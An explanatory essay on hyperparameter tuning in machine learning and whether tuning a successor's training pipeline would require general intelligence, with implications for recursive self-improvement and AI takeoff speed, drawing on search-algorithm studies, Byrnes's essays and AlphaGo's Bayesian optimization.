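# Whether an AI system could tune its own training hyperparameters, and what a bottleneck there would mean for AI takeoff

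## What hyperparameters, tuning and takeoff are

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules that a programmer writes. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model does well on examples. Other settings, such as the size of the model and of each adjustment, have to be chosen before training. Researchers call these settings hyperparameters and the search for good ones tuning. People do part of the tuning by trial and error and leave part of it to search programs. Forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself depend partly on whether an AI system could do all the tuning for its successor. One argument is that tuning a complex system well may already require general intelligence.

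### Parameters and hyperparameters

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, worked with a very small one, of about 50 million parameters, and with a training script by the programmer Andrej Karpathy. Nobody picks those 50 million numbers. Training moves them, update after update, towards values that predict the text better. But the script also contains 14 settings that training never touches, and four of them are enough to show what such settings do:

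- The *learning rate* fixes how far each update moves the parameters. With a low rate the model barely improves in the time available, and with a high one training becomes unstable. The script has separate rates for four groups of parameters. The one for the weight matrices starts at 0.04, and Ferreira and colleagues allowed anything from 0.005 to 0.2.
- The *batch size* is the amount of text the model processes between one update and the next: 524,288 tokens by default.
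- The *depth* is the number of layers in the network, 8 by default, with 4 to 24 allowed.
- *Weight decay* pulls the parameters towards zero, which limits how closely the model can fit the quirks of its training text. The default is 0.2.

*Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) describes hyperparameters as an input to the learning algorithm and parameters as its output. Changing a hyperparameter generally means learning the parameters again. For example, if someone raises a network's depth from 8 to 12, the old parameters no longer fit because the new network has more of them.

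### The inner loop and the outer loop

Tuning therefore involves two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop is training, which keeps the hyperparameters fixed and adjusts the parameters to produce one model. The outer loop compares finished models, changes the hyperparameters and starts the inner loop again. Each pass through the outer loop is a trial, a training run that tests one set of hyperparameters.

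Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, write this down in a form that is worth having. Let λ stand for a complete set of hyperparameters, D for the training data and V for validation data that the model does not train on. A learning algorithm A turns D and λ into a model, and a metric M scores that model on V. The quality of λ is then

f(λ) = M(A(D, λ), V),

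and tuning means finding the λ for which f is best. In the small language model, M is the number of bits per byte that the model needs to encode unseen text, so lower is better, and Karpathy's default settings score about 0.991.

The loops are kept apart because a hyperparameter has to be judged on data outside the training set. Franceschi and colleagues illustrate this with a simple classifier that sorts product reviews into positive and negative. Its training objective is the prediction error plus a penalty for large parameters, and a hyperparameter sets the strength of that penalty. An algorithm that minimized the objective over both the parameters and the hyperparameter would always push the strength down to the lowest permitted value, whatever the data looked like, because a weaker penalty makes the objective smaller. That would remove the penalty, which is there to stop the model from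 fitting its training data too closely.

Held-out data becomes a less reliable test the more it is used to choose between models. When the outer loop picks the best of several hundred models on the same validation set, part of the winner's score is due to luck. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the limits of tuning. The usual remedy is to test the winner on a third set of data that neither loop has used.

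### Why the outer loop is expensive

The outer loop gets information about f only by running A. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, each trial took five minutes on one graphics processor, and each tuning method had 24 hours of training time, enough for 288 full trials. Testing every combination of only three values for each of the 14 settings would take about 4.8 million trials, or about 45 years on the same processor.

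A single observation takes a lot of compute when the model is large. When the company Hugging Face was building a language model with 3 billion parameters, it wanted to know whether a more efficient form of attention (the mechanism by which the network relates each token to earlier ones) would do as well as the standard form. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* reports that the developers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of text to answer this one question about one component, and found that the more efficient form did as well.

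The observations are also noisy. Two trials with identical settings give somewhat different scores because training involves chance, for instance in the starting values of the parameters. Ferreira and colleagues ran one of their search methods three times with different random seeds. Its best run reached 0.9741 bits per byte and its worst 0.9829, a gap about half as large as the improvement from the default settings to the best run. Part of this gap comes from chance in the search itself, so it overstates the noise in a single trial. Still, anyone who ran such a search only once could easily misjudge how good the method was.

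The outer loop usually has no gradient. In the inner loop, the gradient gives the direction in which to change each of the 50 million parameters slightly to reduce the error, which is why training can handle so many at once. A trial in the outer loop returns only a score. Some hyperparameters can't be changed by small amounts, since a network cannot have 8.3 layers, and others exist only under certain conditions, such as the width of the tenth layer, which is meaningless in a network with eight. Gradients for the outer loop are possible for some continuous settings under extra assumptions, as Franceschi and colleagues explain, but applying them to a whole system is harder. The function that relates hyperparameters to the score can also have long flat stretches, several separate optima and sudden drops. When Ferreira and colleagues drew configurations at random from their allowed ranges, 56%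 of the trials failed because the processor ran out of memory.

For these reasons, people who tune models mostly try to find good enough settings in a reasonable time. Hyperparameter optimization (HPO) means using an algorithm to search for these settings. The algorithm proposes trials, records their scores and uses those scores to propose better trials.

### The choices in a language-model pipeline

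The 14 settings of the small model cover a single stage of training. A current language model goes through a whole learning pipeline, the sequence of data preparation, architecture, training stages, reward design and evaluation that produces the finished system. The developers of Instella-MoE, an open model with 16 billion parameters, used six training stages according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026):

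1. pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text;
2. mid-training, which continues on a more selective mixture of data;
3. an extension to longer texts;
4. supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers;
5. preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers;
6. reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers of its own and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

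Every training stage has its own learning rate, length and data, and the stages interact. Instella-MoE contains specialized sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. During preference optimization, its developers switched off the mechanisms that balance the load between experts, to keep the routing from drifting. Nobody could have listed that choice as a numerical setting to tune before knowing that drift was a problem.

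Each share in a training data mixture is a hyperparameter. For the first stage of mid-training, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a mixture of 45% coding, 30% science and mathematics, 15% general knowledge and 10% data kept from pretraining so that the model would not lose what it had learned. The decision to keep old data is also a hyperparameter in a looser sense.

In reinforcement learning, developers must decide what earns a reward. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) rewarded answers that a program could check. A mathematical result had to match the known solution, and code had to pass every test. Where no such check exists, developers often train a separate reward model on human comparisons between answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says developers rarely finish this process in one pass, since they keep revising the preference data, the reward model and the evaluation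 questions.

Evaluating a model also requires decisions. To save time during training, the Apertus developers scored their model on only 100 random questions from each benchmark, and they warn that the scores may differ from those on the full sets. With 100 questions, the standard error can reach five percentage points. They also stopped treating a benchmark of law-exam questions as a fair test because some of it had gone into the training data.

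Technical reports probably make this work look tidier than it was. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says that published accounts show what worked and leave out the late-night debugging and the sudden jumps in training error. A list of final settings doesn't show how many others the developers tried, or which problems they had to notice before there was anything to tune.

### Numerical settings, structural choices and the choice of metric

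The literature often puts all these choices under one symbol. *Open Problems in Applied Deep Learning* (2023), for example, counts the learning rate, the depth of the network and the choice between entire families of architecture as hyperparameters alike. That is convenient for notation, but it hides differences in how hard the choices are to automate. A division into three kinds is more useful:

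- **Numerical settings** are values on a known scale, such as the learning rate, the batch size, weight decay, the number of layers or the share of code in a data mixture.
- **Structural choices** concern which parts exist and how they fit together: the type of attention, the order of the training stages, the list of data sources from which a mixture draws.
- **The choice of metric** is the decision about what counts as a better model. It includes the validation score that guides the outer loop and the reward in reinforcement learning.

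The borders are not perfectly sharp. A developer who trains a model on a weighted sum of several objectives can treat the weights as numbers to tune, although they also reflect how much the developer cares about each objective. A structural choice can also be tuned once somebody has listed the options. Karpathy's script has one such setting, the pattern of short-range and long-range attention, and Ferreira and colleagues let the search methods choose among six patterns.

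Someone still has to define the search space, the set of configurations that a tuning method may try, and the method can't find anything outside it. Franceschi and colleagues describe an experiment by Yogatama and co-workers on the product reviews. The researchers let the search decide how to turn text into features, a step that others had fixed in advance. A simple linear classifier then reached 91.56% accuracy, against 91.58% and 92.22% for two convolutional neural networks. Most of the credit seems to belong to the people who widened the space rather than to the search algorithm. In the study of the small language model, a program extracted the 14 settings from the script, but the researchers still set the ranges by hand.

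In the formula above, the metric M is fixed before the search begins, and f ranks hyperparameters only relative to it. No number of trials will show that M was the wrong thing to measure unless someone brings in another standard to judge it by. Bischl and colleagues similarly distinguish the inner loss, which training minimizes, from the outer measure, which captures what the user wants. The two often differ because the outer measure is awkward to optimize directly. The metric need not involve accuracy, since developers also tune for speed or memory use.

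### AutoML and general intelligence

Automated machine learning (AutoML) tries to automate the choices in a learning pipeline. Hyperparameter optimization (HPO) is its oldest core part, and neural architecture search (NAS) extends the automation to the design of neural networks. *AutonoML* (Kedziora, Musial and Gabrys, 2024) observes that computers took over model training long ago, but the typical data scientist still selects the model, the evaluation metric and the validation method. *A Very Brief and Critical Discussion on AutoML* (Liu, 2018) uses the term "generalized AutoML" only for a system that would need no expert.

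General intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems in most domains about as well as a capable human. An AI that has it is called an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A program that can only play one game is not an AGI, even if it beats every human at that game.

A separate program tuned the hyperparameters of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Franceschi and colleagues report that this tuning raised AlphaGo's win rate against an earlier configuration from 50% to 66.5%. Neither program had general intelligence. The tuning program did not need to understand Go, because people had given it a list of settings and an unambiguous score.

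### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors, which then improve it further. A bootstrapping bottleneck is a step in this process that the current AI cannot do, so progress at that step depends on humans or a more capable AI from elsewhere. Tuning may be one such step.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and people disagree about how long it will take and how smooth it will be. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sets out two well-known positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a gradual takeoff, and his test for one is whether world output doubles within some four-year period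 before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### Tuning another model and tuning a successor

Much of the evidence on whether AI can tune AI comes from agents, which are language models that repeatedly edit code, run experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. In most of the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, a language model with up to 27 billion parameters proposed settings for a model with 50 million, so the tuner was up to about 540 times as large as the model it tuned. The small model could not have replaced the tuner, however well it turned out, and the experiments did not improve the tuner itself.

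When an AI tunes its own successor, a full trial takes about as much compute as training the successor, so a five-minute experiment can serve only as a proxy run, a small training run whose lessons may not hold at full size. The metric is also harder to choose. Bits per byte is enough to rank small models on web text, but a successor has to be better at research, among many other things, and somebody must decide how to measure that before the outer loop can begin. Success feeds back into the tuning only in this case, because the improved model becomes the next tuner.

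## The argument that tuning may require general intelligence

The argument for a bottleneck at tuning has five steps. It is a reconstruction, because the writers discussed below defend or attack parts of it but none of them makes the whole argument.

1. A very capable AI system needs a complex learning pipeline, with many numerical settings, many structural choices and a choice of metric.
2. These choices affect one another, so people can't settle them one at a time, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.
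3. People still find good combinations, because they can diagnose a failed run, draw analogies with systems that worked and reason from theories about how training behaves.
4. Diagnosis, analogy and theory, applied to problems that nobody has met before, amount to general intelligence.
5. Until the first AGI exists, only humans have general intelligence, so humans must tune the first AGI.

The conclusion applies only to the first AGI, since an AGI could tune its successors if tuning requires only general intelligence. Humans could also still use as much software as they like. The conclusion does rule out an AI below human generality improving itself, unaided, until it reaches general intelligence.

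### Impossible or merely too expensive

The claim that tuning requires general intelligence has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, nothing short of general intelligence can tune the training pipeline, however much computing power it gets. In the weak form, a simpler tuner would eventually succeed but would need too many trials to be practical.

The weak form holds that a tuner without general intelligence would need more compute than any realistic budget allows. The compute needed is the number of trials multiplied by the compute per trial. The weak form could therefore become false without any progress towards AGI, because a better search algorithm could reduce the number of trials, a reliable proxy run could reduce the compute per trial, or budgets could grow. None of these changes would affect the strong form.

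Forecasts depend on which form of the argument is true. If the strong form is true, extra compute never removes the need for humans. If only the weak form is true, each increase in compute lets simpler tuners handle somewhat more complex pipelines, and there may be no sharp threshold.

### Complexity and the number of combinations

Current systems mostly support the claim that capable AI needs a complex pipeline. Instella-MoE went through six training stages. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, combined supervised learning with pointer networks and several reinforcement-learning techniques. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, points out that people wrote every part of that learning algorithm, except perhaps the values of some adjustable parameters. A commenter on the essay replied that OpenAI Five, a program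 that played the video game Dota 2, needed little more than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, a shaped reward, an architecture and hyperparameter tuning. Simple pipelines can evidently produce capable systems, though even this one needed tuning.

The difficulty of tuning depends more on how much a tuner learns from each trial than on the number of combinations, even though nobody can try them all. Karpathy's script has 14 settings, and trying three values for each gives 4.8 million combinations. Picking out one of them takes log₂(3¹⁴), or about 22, bits of information, so 23 trials would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining combinations. Real trials fall far short of that, because a bad score doesn't reveal which setting caused it.

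Intelligence could help here because an engineer can read the whole log of a trial, while a typical search program gets one number back. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, more than half of the randomly drawn configurations ran out of memory. An engineer who sees that error once or twice can work out roughly which combinations of depth and batch size won't fit, and skip them. Working out this rule takes intelligence, but the engineer can then write it into the search program, which will avoid the same configurations without any understanding of memory.

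### The exchange under the Bankless interview

In a forum discussion under the transcript of Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast Bankless, two commenters argued about how hard it is to design a successor. One of them, an engineer who works on the software that runs AI models, held that writing the next AI need not be complex. The engineer described a network as a series of layers, where the designer only picks each layer's type and how to connect it. Larger systems are several networks joined the same way. Every design is therefore a coordinate in a search space, and even a simple reinforcement-learning program could propose designs, because it only has to output a number. Each design would then be scored on a large collection of automatically graded tasks.

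The other commenter, who holds a doctorate in computer science, replied that Yudkowsky had instead meant the job of human researchers, who invent new tasks, datasets, architectures and training methods. When a model has nothing left to gain on a benchmark, human engineers add harder problems. An AI that could do their job would also add harder problems, so having nothing left to gain on one benchmark would not stop it.

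The engineer is right that any AI design can be represented as a string of numbers, since any computer file is one. But that doesn't help anyone find the good designs. The engineer granted this, saying that blind guessing would fail because the space of designs is too large, and that the simplest programs would design AGIs badly. The estimated cost of a serious attempt was a few billion dollars. Humans would build the framework that defines the space, with a little help from language models. Humans would also write the graders, and the engineer expected the graders' limits to cap how capable the resulting systems could become.

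The disagreement was therefore narrower than it looked. The engineer left the search space and the metric largely to people, and the computer scientist left them to an AI that already matches human researchers. Neither showed whether a much less capable AI could make these choices. The coordinates are evidence against the idea that proposing a design takes insight, but not against the claim that finding a good one without insight takes too many resources.

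### Evolution as a tuner

Evolution produced an intelligent learning system without being intelligent itself. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes describes more than 90% of the human brain by volume as a set of learning algorithms with initially random outputs and "innate neural architectures and innate hyperparameters". If so, a lifetime of learning corresponds to the inner loop, and natural selection acted as the outer loop that set the architecture and the hyperparameters. It also set the innate drives, such as hunger and probably curiosity, which serve as a reward function.

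If this picture is even roughly right, the strong form is false as it stands. Random variation and selection produced numerical settings and structures good enough for general intelligence, without diagnosis, analogy or theory. The choice of metric is a partial exception. Nobody had to choose one for evolution, because organisms that failed to reproduce were eliminated automatically, but an AI project has no such built-in standard.

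Repeating evolution's search would take a long time. Byrnes dates the earliest vertebrates, which already had simpler versions of these learning algorithms, to half a billion years ago. Assuming roughly one generation a year, that is 500 million rounds of trial and error in sequence, each with a whole population of animals as parallel trials. Running only one five-minute trial per round would take about 4,750 years. Five minutes is very optimistic, because Byrnes expects an early AGI algorithm to need at least weeks or months to learn about the world from scratch. At one month per trial, the 500 million rounds would take over 40 million years.

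This figure may be too high or too low. Selection favoured whatever helped animals reproduce, so most of those trials had little to do with intelligence, and a search aimed at intelligence might need far fewer. Byrnes adds that early humans lacked a culture full of ideas to learn from. Sharing ideas brought no benefit unless others were listening, and vice versa. This problem, rather than poor settings, may explain part of the long wait for technological civilization, and AI developers don't face it. However, a selection effect could make the figure too low. Nobody would be around to count the trials on a planet where the search never succeeded, so human existence shows that such a search can succeed but gives little idea of how often it does.

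Evolution refutes the strong form but not the weak form. Adding the condition "with resources that a human project could have" to the strong form would avoid the refutation, but it would also make the claim identical to the weak form.

The brain also gives an example of a choice a learner can't make for itself. Byrnes argues that an AGI would need a built-in curiosity drive early in training, when it knows nothing about the world. Its developers could probably switch the drive off later, because the system would have learned that seeking information is useful. He calls this a bootstrapping issue. Something outside the new system has to set the drive at the start, but an earlier AI could do that. The example therefore counts against a system that tunes itself from the start of training, but not against one that tunes a successor.

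### Byrnes's case against the evolution analogy

Byrnes's 2021 essay argues against a forecast, made by some writers on AI safety, that AGI will arise much as the brain did. In this forecast, an automated search finds an AGI algorithm that its programmers don't understand. Byrnes distinguishes a search that acts as "lead designer", working out what the algorithm is and how it learns, from one that adjusts a handful of readable parameters in human-written code. Hyperparameter search and neural architecture search are of the second kind, and he finds it entirely plausible that they will be part of AGI development.

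He doubts the lead-designer search because of a rule about which algorithms suit automated design. They should take little compute to run, so that a search can test them millions of times, and they should be too complicated for people to write by hand. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture such things as the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm meets neither, because it may run for weeks on a supercomputer and works by a few general principles, such as gradient descent or the assumption that things seen once are likely to appear again.

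The running time also limits how much information a search can gather. If every run takes weeks or months, an outer loop completes few of them during a project, and Byrnes estimates that it collects "only dozens of bits of information". That is enough to tune hyperparameters in a space that people have already narrowed, but far too little to invent a learning algorithm. He expects programmers with such slow runs to inspect each result, form hypotheses and run small tests. This is close to the claim that good choices depend on diagnosis and theory.

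However, Byrnes does not defend the argument about tuning. He assigns tuning values to automated search and designing the algorithm to people. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he expects implementing, debugging, scaling up and training a known algorithm to add only a couple of years. His essay supports a bottleneck at structural choices, and the reason it gives, the resources each trial requires, fits the weak form.

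Several commenters disagreed with Byrnes, and some of their objections bear directly on tuning.

One commenter objected that the essay ignored research in which automated search had found learning algorithms. The most direct example was a 2021 paper by Co-Reyes and others, in which an evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method for teaching a program to predict future reward. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied only the loss function, which by his calculation held at most 104 bits of information. Humans had written the thousands of lines of code around it, and the researchers had made sure in advance that the search space could express existing methods. His account of who did what is fair, but 104 bits is already more than a few dozen, so the amount a search can find depends heavily on how much computation each trial takes.

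Another objection was that machine learning already relies on automated search far more than other branches of engineering do, and that trained models had improved enormously while the algorithms that train them had changed rather little. Byrnes conceded that his comparison with other branches, such as aircraft design, had limits. But he added that people had also kept improving the training algorithms, citing the transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

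The most serious objection concerned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input without any change to its parameters. Commenters saw this as a learning algorithm that training had discovered without anyone writing it. Byrnes thought it was the wrong kind of learning for AGI, because the model could not keep expanding its knowledge without further training. A commenter pointed out that such models were working competently over longer and longer texts, and recommended extrapolating that trend instead. If training can produce new ways of learning as a by-product, the outer loop needs to find much less than Byrnes assumed, and people may not need to design some of the structure he leaves to them.

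The same commenter took the slow progress of such research as evidence that a fully automated approach would take something like 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸, not that it would never work. On this reading, a disappointing record for automated design suggests that the approach needs far more computation, in this case 100,000 times more, which supports the weak form of the argument but not the strong form.

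In the comments, Byrnes guesses that it takes hundreds or low thousands of bits to specify the connections among the brain's dozens or hundreds of cortical regions, each with its own hyperparameters. He estimates that an outer loop with month-long trials would collect dozens of bits. The rest has to come from elsewhere, and he lists neuroanatomy, educated guesses by people who understand the algorithm, and systems that form useful connections on the fly. The first two sources involve people with broad knowledge, but the third does not. He makes clear that all the figures are guesses, so the gap is suggestive at best.

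The essay also predicts a slowdown after training. If a system needs to sort a list and its designers didn't know this, the search has to build a sorting procedure from the network's available operations, mostly matrix multiplication, and the result runs far more slowly than ordinary sorting code. Nobody in the discussion measured the slowdown, but Byrnes expects it to be orders of magnitude, while a commenter expects well under a factor of ten for almost any useful algorithm, provided that the designers pick an architecture that suits the hardware.

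### Whether a task that people do with intelligence requires intelligence

The claim that diagnosis, analogy and theory amount to general intelligence is based on how people tune hyperparameters. But people use general intelligence for almost everything they do, so the fact that they use it for tuning doesn't show that tuning requires it.

Chess is a familiar counterexample. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, although it had no ability outside chess. It used a very fast but far from exhaustive search and an evaluation function that people had helped to build. Someone could once have argued that a machine would need general intelligence to play at the highest level, because there are far too many possible games to search them all, and strong human players recall similar positions, work out what went wrong in lost games and reason from general principles.

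The chess example shows that the inference is invalid, but it doesn't establish that a program without general intelligence could handle tuning, because chess is better suited to machines. A program can test a move in a tiny fraction of a second, the rules never change, and checkmate is unambiguous. Trials of a large model are slow and noisy, developers can always add new options, and they may have the wrong metric. Tuning a fixed list of numerical settings against a fixed score is quite like chess, and a program without general intelligence did it for AlphaGo. The decision by Instella-MoE's developers to switch off load balancing, after they recognized that routing could drift, is much less like chess.

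An AI could also be excellent at finding faults in training runs without being generally intelligent. It might be hopeless at law, cooking or raising money. The strong form therefore depends on the claim that an AI can't be good at diagnosis without being competent in most other domains. This is the least supported of the five steps. It has some support because machine learning does take ideas from other fields, as with Byrnes's suggestion that researchers copy architectures from neuroanatomy. But reading neuroanatomy requires much less than competence in most domains.

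### What the formal results show

Three groups of mathematical results might seem to settle whether a program can tune a learning system. All of them are easy to over-read.

The no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready compare search methods across all possible problems. As Adrian de Wynter explains in *Some Computational Aspects of NAS*, a very large class of search algorithms has the same average performance over all tasks, which is no better than that of random search. Suppose, for example, that there are three learning rates and each either works or fails, giving eight equally likely cases. Finding out that the low rate works gives no information about the middle one, which works in two of the four remaining cases. No rule for choosing the next trial is therefore better than any other.

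The no-free-lunch theorems show that a tuner needs some assumption that fits its problem, but they don't show that it must be intelligent to have one. In real training, neighbouring learning rates usually give similar scores, and a search program can exploit that with a simple assumption of smoothness. The theorems also apply to people, so a human expert would do no better than random search when averaged over every conceivable problem.

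De Wynter also uses the theorems to explain why many methods for neural architecture search fail to beat random search. He expects methods to do better when candidate designs exchange information, as in coevolution, where candidates develop in response to one another. His explanation applies the theorems loosely, since they average over all tasks, while researchers test their methods on a few related ones.

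The second group of results concerns whether an algorithm can find the best design at all. De Wynter summarizes his own paper on this, which covers three versions of the problem:

- **Zero error and no limit on length.** No algorithm can solve this in general. Checking that a program never makes an error is at least as hard as the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, and no algorithm can answer that for every program.
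- **The best program of a fixed length.** A computer can solve this, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids explosive growth of the running time in the worst case.
- **The best program in a suitably small subset.** This takes only moderately longer than training a single fixed architecture (a polynomial factor, in technical terms).

None of this shows that people can do something programs can't. Human engineers can't solve the undecidable version either, but they have built useful networks by looking for designs that are good enough. The tractable version doesn't specify how to pick a small subset that contains a good design. People make that choice whenever they define a search space, and the result doesn't show whether a program could make it.

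The third result is the most relevant because it is about a machine that finds a learning algorithm by itself. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) starts with a task in which each example is a string of d bits, labelled 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1. Ordinary neural networks with gradient-based training struggle to learn to predict the label, but Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, finds the subset from a number of examples proportional to d.

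Their network reuses one small set of weights within and across layers, so even a huge network has only a handful of weights to choose. Some choice of those weights makes it carry out Gaussian elimination, or any other efficient learning algorithm that fits in a short program. The procedure draws these weights at random, uses ordinary gradient descent to store the training examples in a few additional layers, tests the result on held-out data, and starts again with new weights. With high probability it finds weights that do about as well as the best short algorithm, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

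This blind search provably discovers a learning algorithm. Like evolution, it counts against the strong form of the argument, at least for learning algorithms that a short program can describe. The proof treats the length of the program as fixed, which makes the number of candidate programs a constant, but that constant can be enormous. There are about a million programs of 20 bits and about 10⁶⁰ of 200 bits. Goel and colleagues say that the constants in their analysis are much too large for practical use.

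They also note that grid search, which tries evenly spaced values of every setting, provably works for a fixed number of hyperparameters if a small change in a setting can only change the error by a limited amount. If the required accuracy takes ten values per setting, then k settings take 10ᵏ trials. The 14 settings of the small language model would need 10¹⁴ trials, which at five minutes each would occupy one processor for about 950 million years. Practical search methods do far better than a grid, but the theorem doesn't cover them. As with evolution, success is possible in principle but takes an absurd number of trials, as the weak form predicts for a tuner that learns almost nothing from its failures.

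### Observations that would count for and against each form

Testing the strong form requires defining general intelligence beforehand. If observers call an AI general because it tunes well, no result could refute the claim. The definition used so far, competence in unfamiliar problems across most domains, at least allows for an AI that tunes well without being generally intelligent.

Evolution is already a counterexample to the strong form as a claim about what is possible. A direct counterexample among machines would be an AI that clearly lacks competence in many ordinary domains but handles a whole pipeline, from raw data to finished model, as well as expert teams do. It would have to choose the structure and the metric itself, because people deserve part of the credit for a success within a search space they defined. Evidence for the strong form is harder to imagine, since no number of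 failures proves impossibility. The strongest evidence would be that narrow systems stay behind however many trials they get, and that training an AI specifically to tune models never helps it with an unfamiliar pipeline.

The weak form is easier to test because it makes quantitative predictions. It gains support if simple search needs steeply more trials as the pipeline grows, if settings from proxy runs fail at full size, and if a tuner that can diagnose problems gets the same result in far fewer trials. It loses support if simple search matches experts on an equal compute budget even when the search space includes structural choices, or if small runs predict the right settings for large ones. A fair comparison would have to count the effort people put into defining the search space, since leaving it out makes simple search look more capable than it is.

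## Controlled tests of search algorithms that tune hyperparameters

Even a coarse grid search over the 14 settings in Karpathy's script would take too long. Trying five values for each setting gives 5¹⁴, or about 6.1 billion, combinations. At five minutes per trial, one graphics processor would need about 58,000 years to test them all. If every search method scaled this badly, the weak form of the argument would already hold for a very small language model.

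In practice, search algorithms find good settings for such a model in a few hundred trials. They can do this because usually only a few settings have a large effect on the score, and because neighbouring values tend to give similar scores. Each trial therefore provides information about many untested configurations.

### Random search

The simplest alternative to a grid is to run a fixed number of trials, drawing every setting at random from its range each time, and keep the best configuration. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) explains why this works better than a grid. Suppose only one of two settings matters and the budget allows nine trials. A three-by-three grid tests three values of the important setting, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different values.

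"Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization" compared random search with grid search on eight image-classification tasks, such as recognizing rotated digits or judging whether a rectangle is tall or wide. Other researchers had already tuned small neural networks on these tasks, using grids of about 100 trials on average. Random search over seven settings did as well or better with eight trials. Only one to four of the seven settings mattered on any one task. The learning rate always mattered, but the others varied by task, so no single small grid would have suited every task.

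The chance that at least one of T random trials lands in a good region is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ,

where p is the share of the search space that the region occupies. The number of settings does not appear in this formula. If the good region takes up 1% of the space, 300 trials hit it with a probability of 95%. If three settings matter and each has to fall in the best fifth of its range, p is 1/125 and random search needs 125 trials on average. But if all 14 settings had to do so, p would be 1 in 6.1 billion and random search would be as hopeless as the full grid.

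Bergstra and Bengio also tried a harder problem, deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network with up to 32 settings. Experts had tuned these using manual search and small grids, in 41 trials on average. With 128 trials, random search found a better model than the experts on one of the eight tasks, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. The experts chose each new trial based on earlier results and carried experience from one task to the next. This suggests that human judgement saves trials, which supports part of the argument about tuning.

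A program can also learn from earlier trials. In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues (2011) applied two such programs to the most difficult deep-belief-network tasks and got significantly better results than any previously reported. At the time, as the paper's abstract states, people could be very efficient when only a few trials were possible, but algorithms found better results when there was enough computing power for more.

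### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization is the standard way to learn from earlier trials. It works as follows:

1. Run a few trials, often with random settings.
2. Fit a *surrogate*, a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of any configuration and how uncertain the prediction is. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations have similar scores. Its predictions are confident near past trials and uncertain far from them.
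3. Rate many candidate configurations with an *acquisition function*, which turns the prediction and its uncertainty into a single number, and pick the candidate with the highest rating.
4. Run that trial, add its score to the data, update the surrogate and go back to step 3.

A popular acquisition function is the expected improvement,

EI(λ) = E[max(f(λ) − f\*, 0)],

where f\* is usually the best score so far and E is the average over the scores that the surrogate considers possible. Suppose the best score is 60. The surrogate predicts 61 for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 58 for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 6. Candidate A beats 60 with a probability of 84%, and candidate B with a probability of only 37%. But the expected improvement is about 1.1 points for A and 1.5 for B, because B could turn out to be much better. The algorithm therefore tries B. It explores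 unfamiliar settings because of this formula, without any idea of what the settings do.

### The tuning of AlphaGo

DeepMind used Bayesian optimization throughout the development of AlphaGo, tuning between 3 and 10 settings at a time (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018, *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*). These settings controlled how AlphaGo used its trained networks during a game, for instance how widely it searched for moves. The team already had fairly reliable ways of tuning the networks' training, so the case shows what an algorithm can do with a noisy system that is resource-intensive to test, but provides little evidence about tuning training.

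In each trial, a version with new settings played games against a fixed baseline version. The team had first tried a grid search on one setting at a time, with 1,000 games for each value. At that rate, testing six settings with five values each would have taken 8.3 days on 400 graphics processors. With Bayesian optimization, the team ran only 50 games per trial and gave the surrogate model an estimate of the noise in each result.

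Tuning AlphaGo's search settings raised its win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round of development before the match with Lee Sedol, and to 64.4% in another. The abstract gives 66.5% for the version that played the match, but the body of the paper reports that figure for tuning a formula that allocates thinking time to moves, measured against a fixed 30 seconds per move. All of these results come from AlphaGo playing itself and may not carry over exactly to other opponents. Chen and colleagues did not test rival algorithms on the same budget, so this is a case report and not a controlled comparison.

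Still, the case is relevant to the claim that interacting choices call for human judgement. The best settings were very different from the ones people had found by hand. Because the settings were correlated, adjusting them one at a time, or in some cases even in pairs, would not have reached the best values, whereas the algorithm could change them all together.

The team also tuned fast versions of AlphaGo that generated training games for later networks. Four key versions gained between 129 and 300 Elo points, and a 300-point lead corresponds to winning about 85% of games. Automatic tuning improved the data that later networks learned from, although people ran the process.

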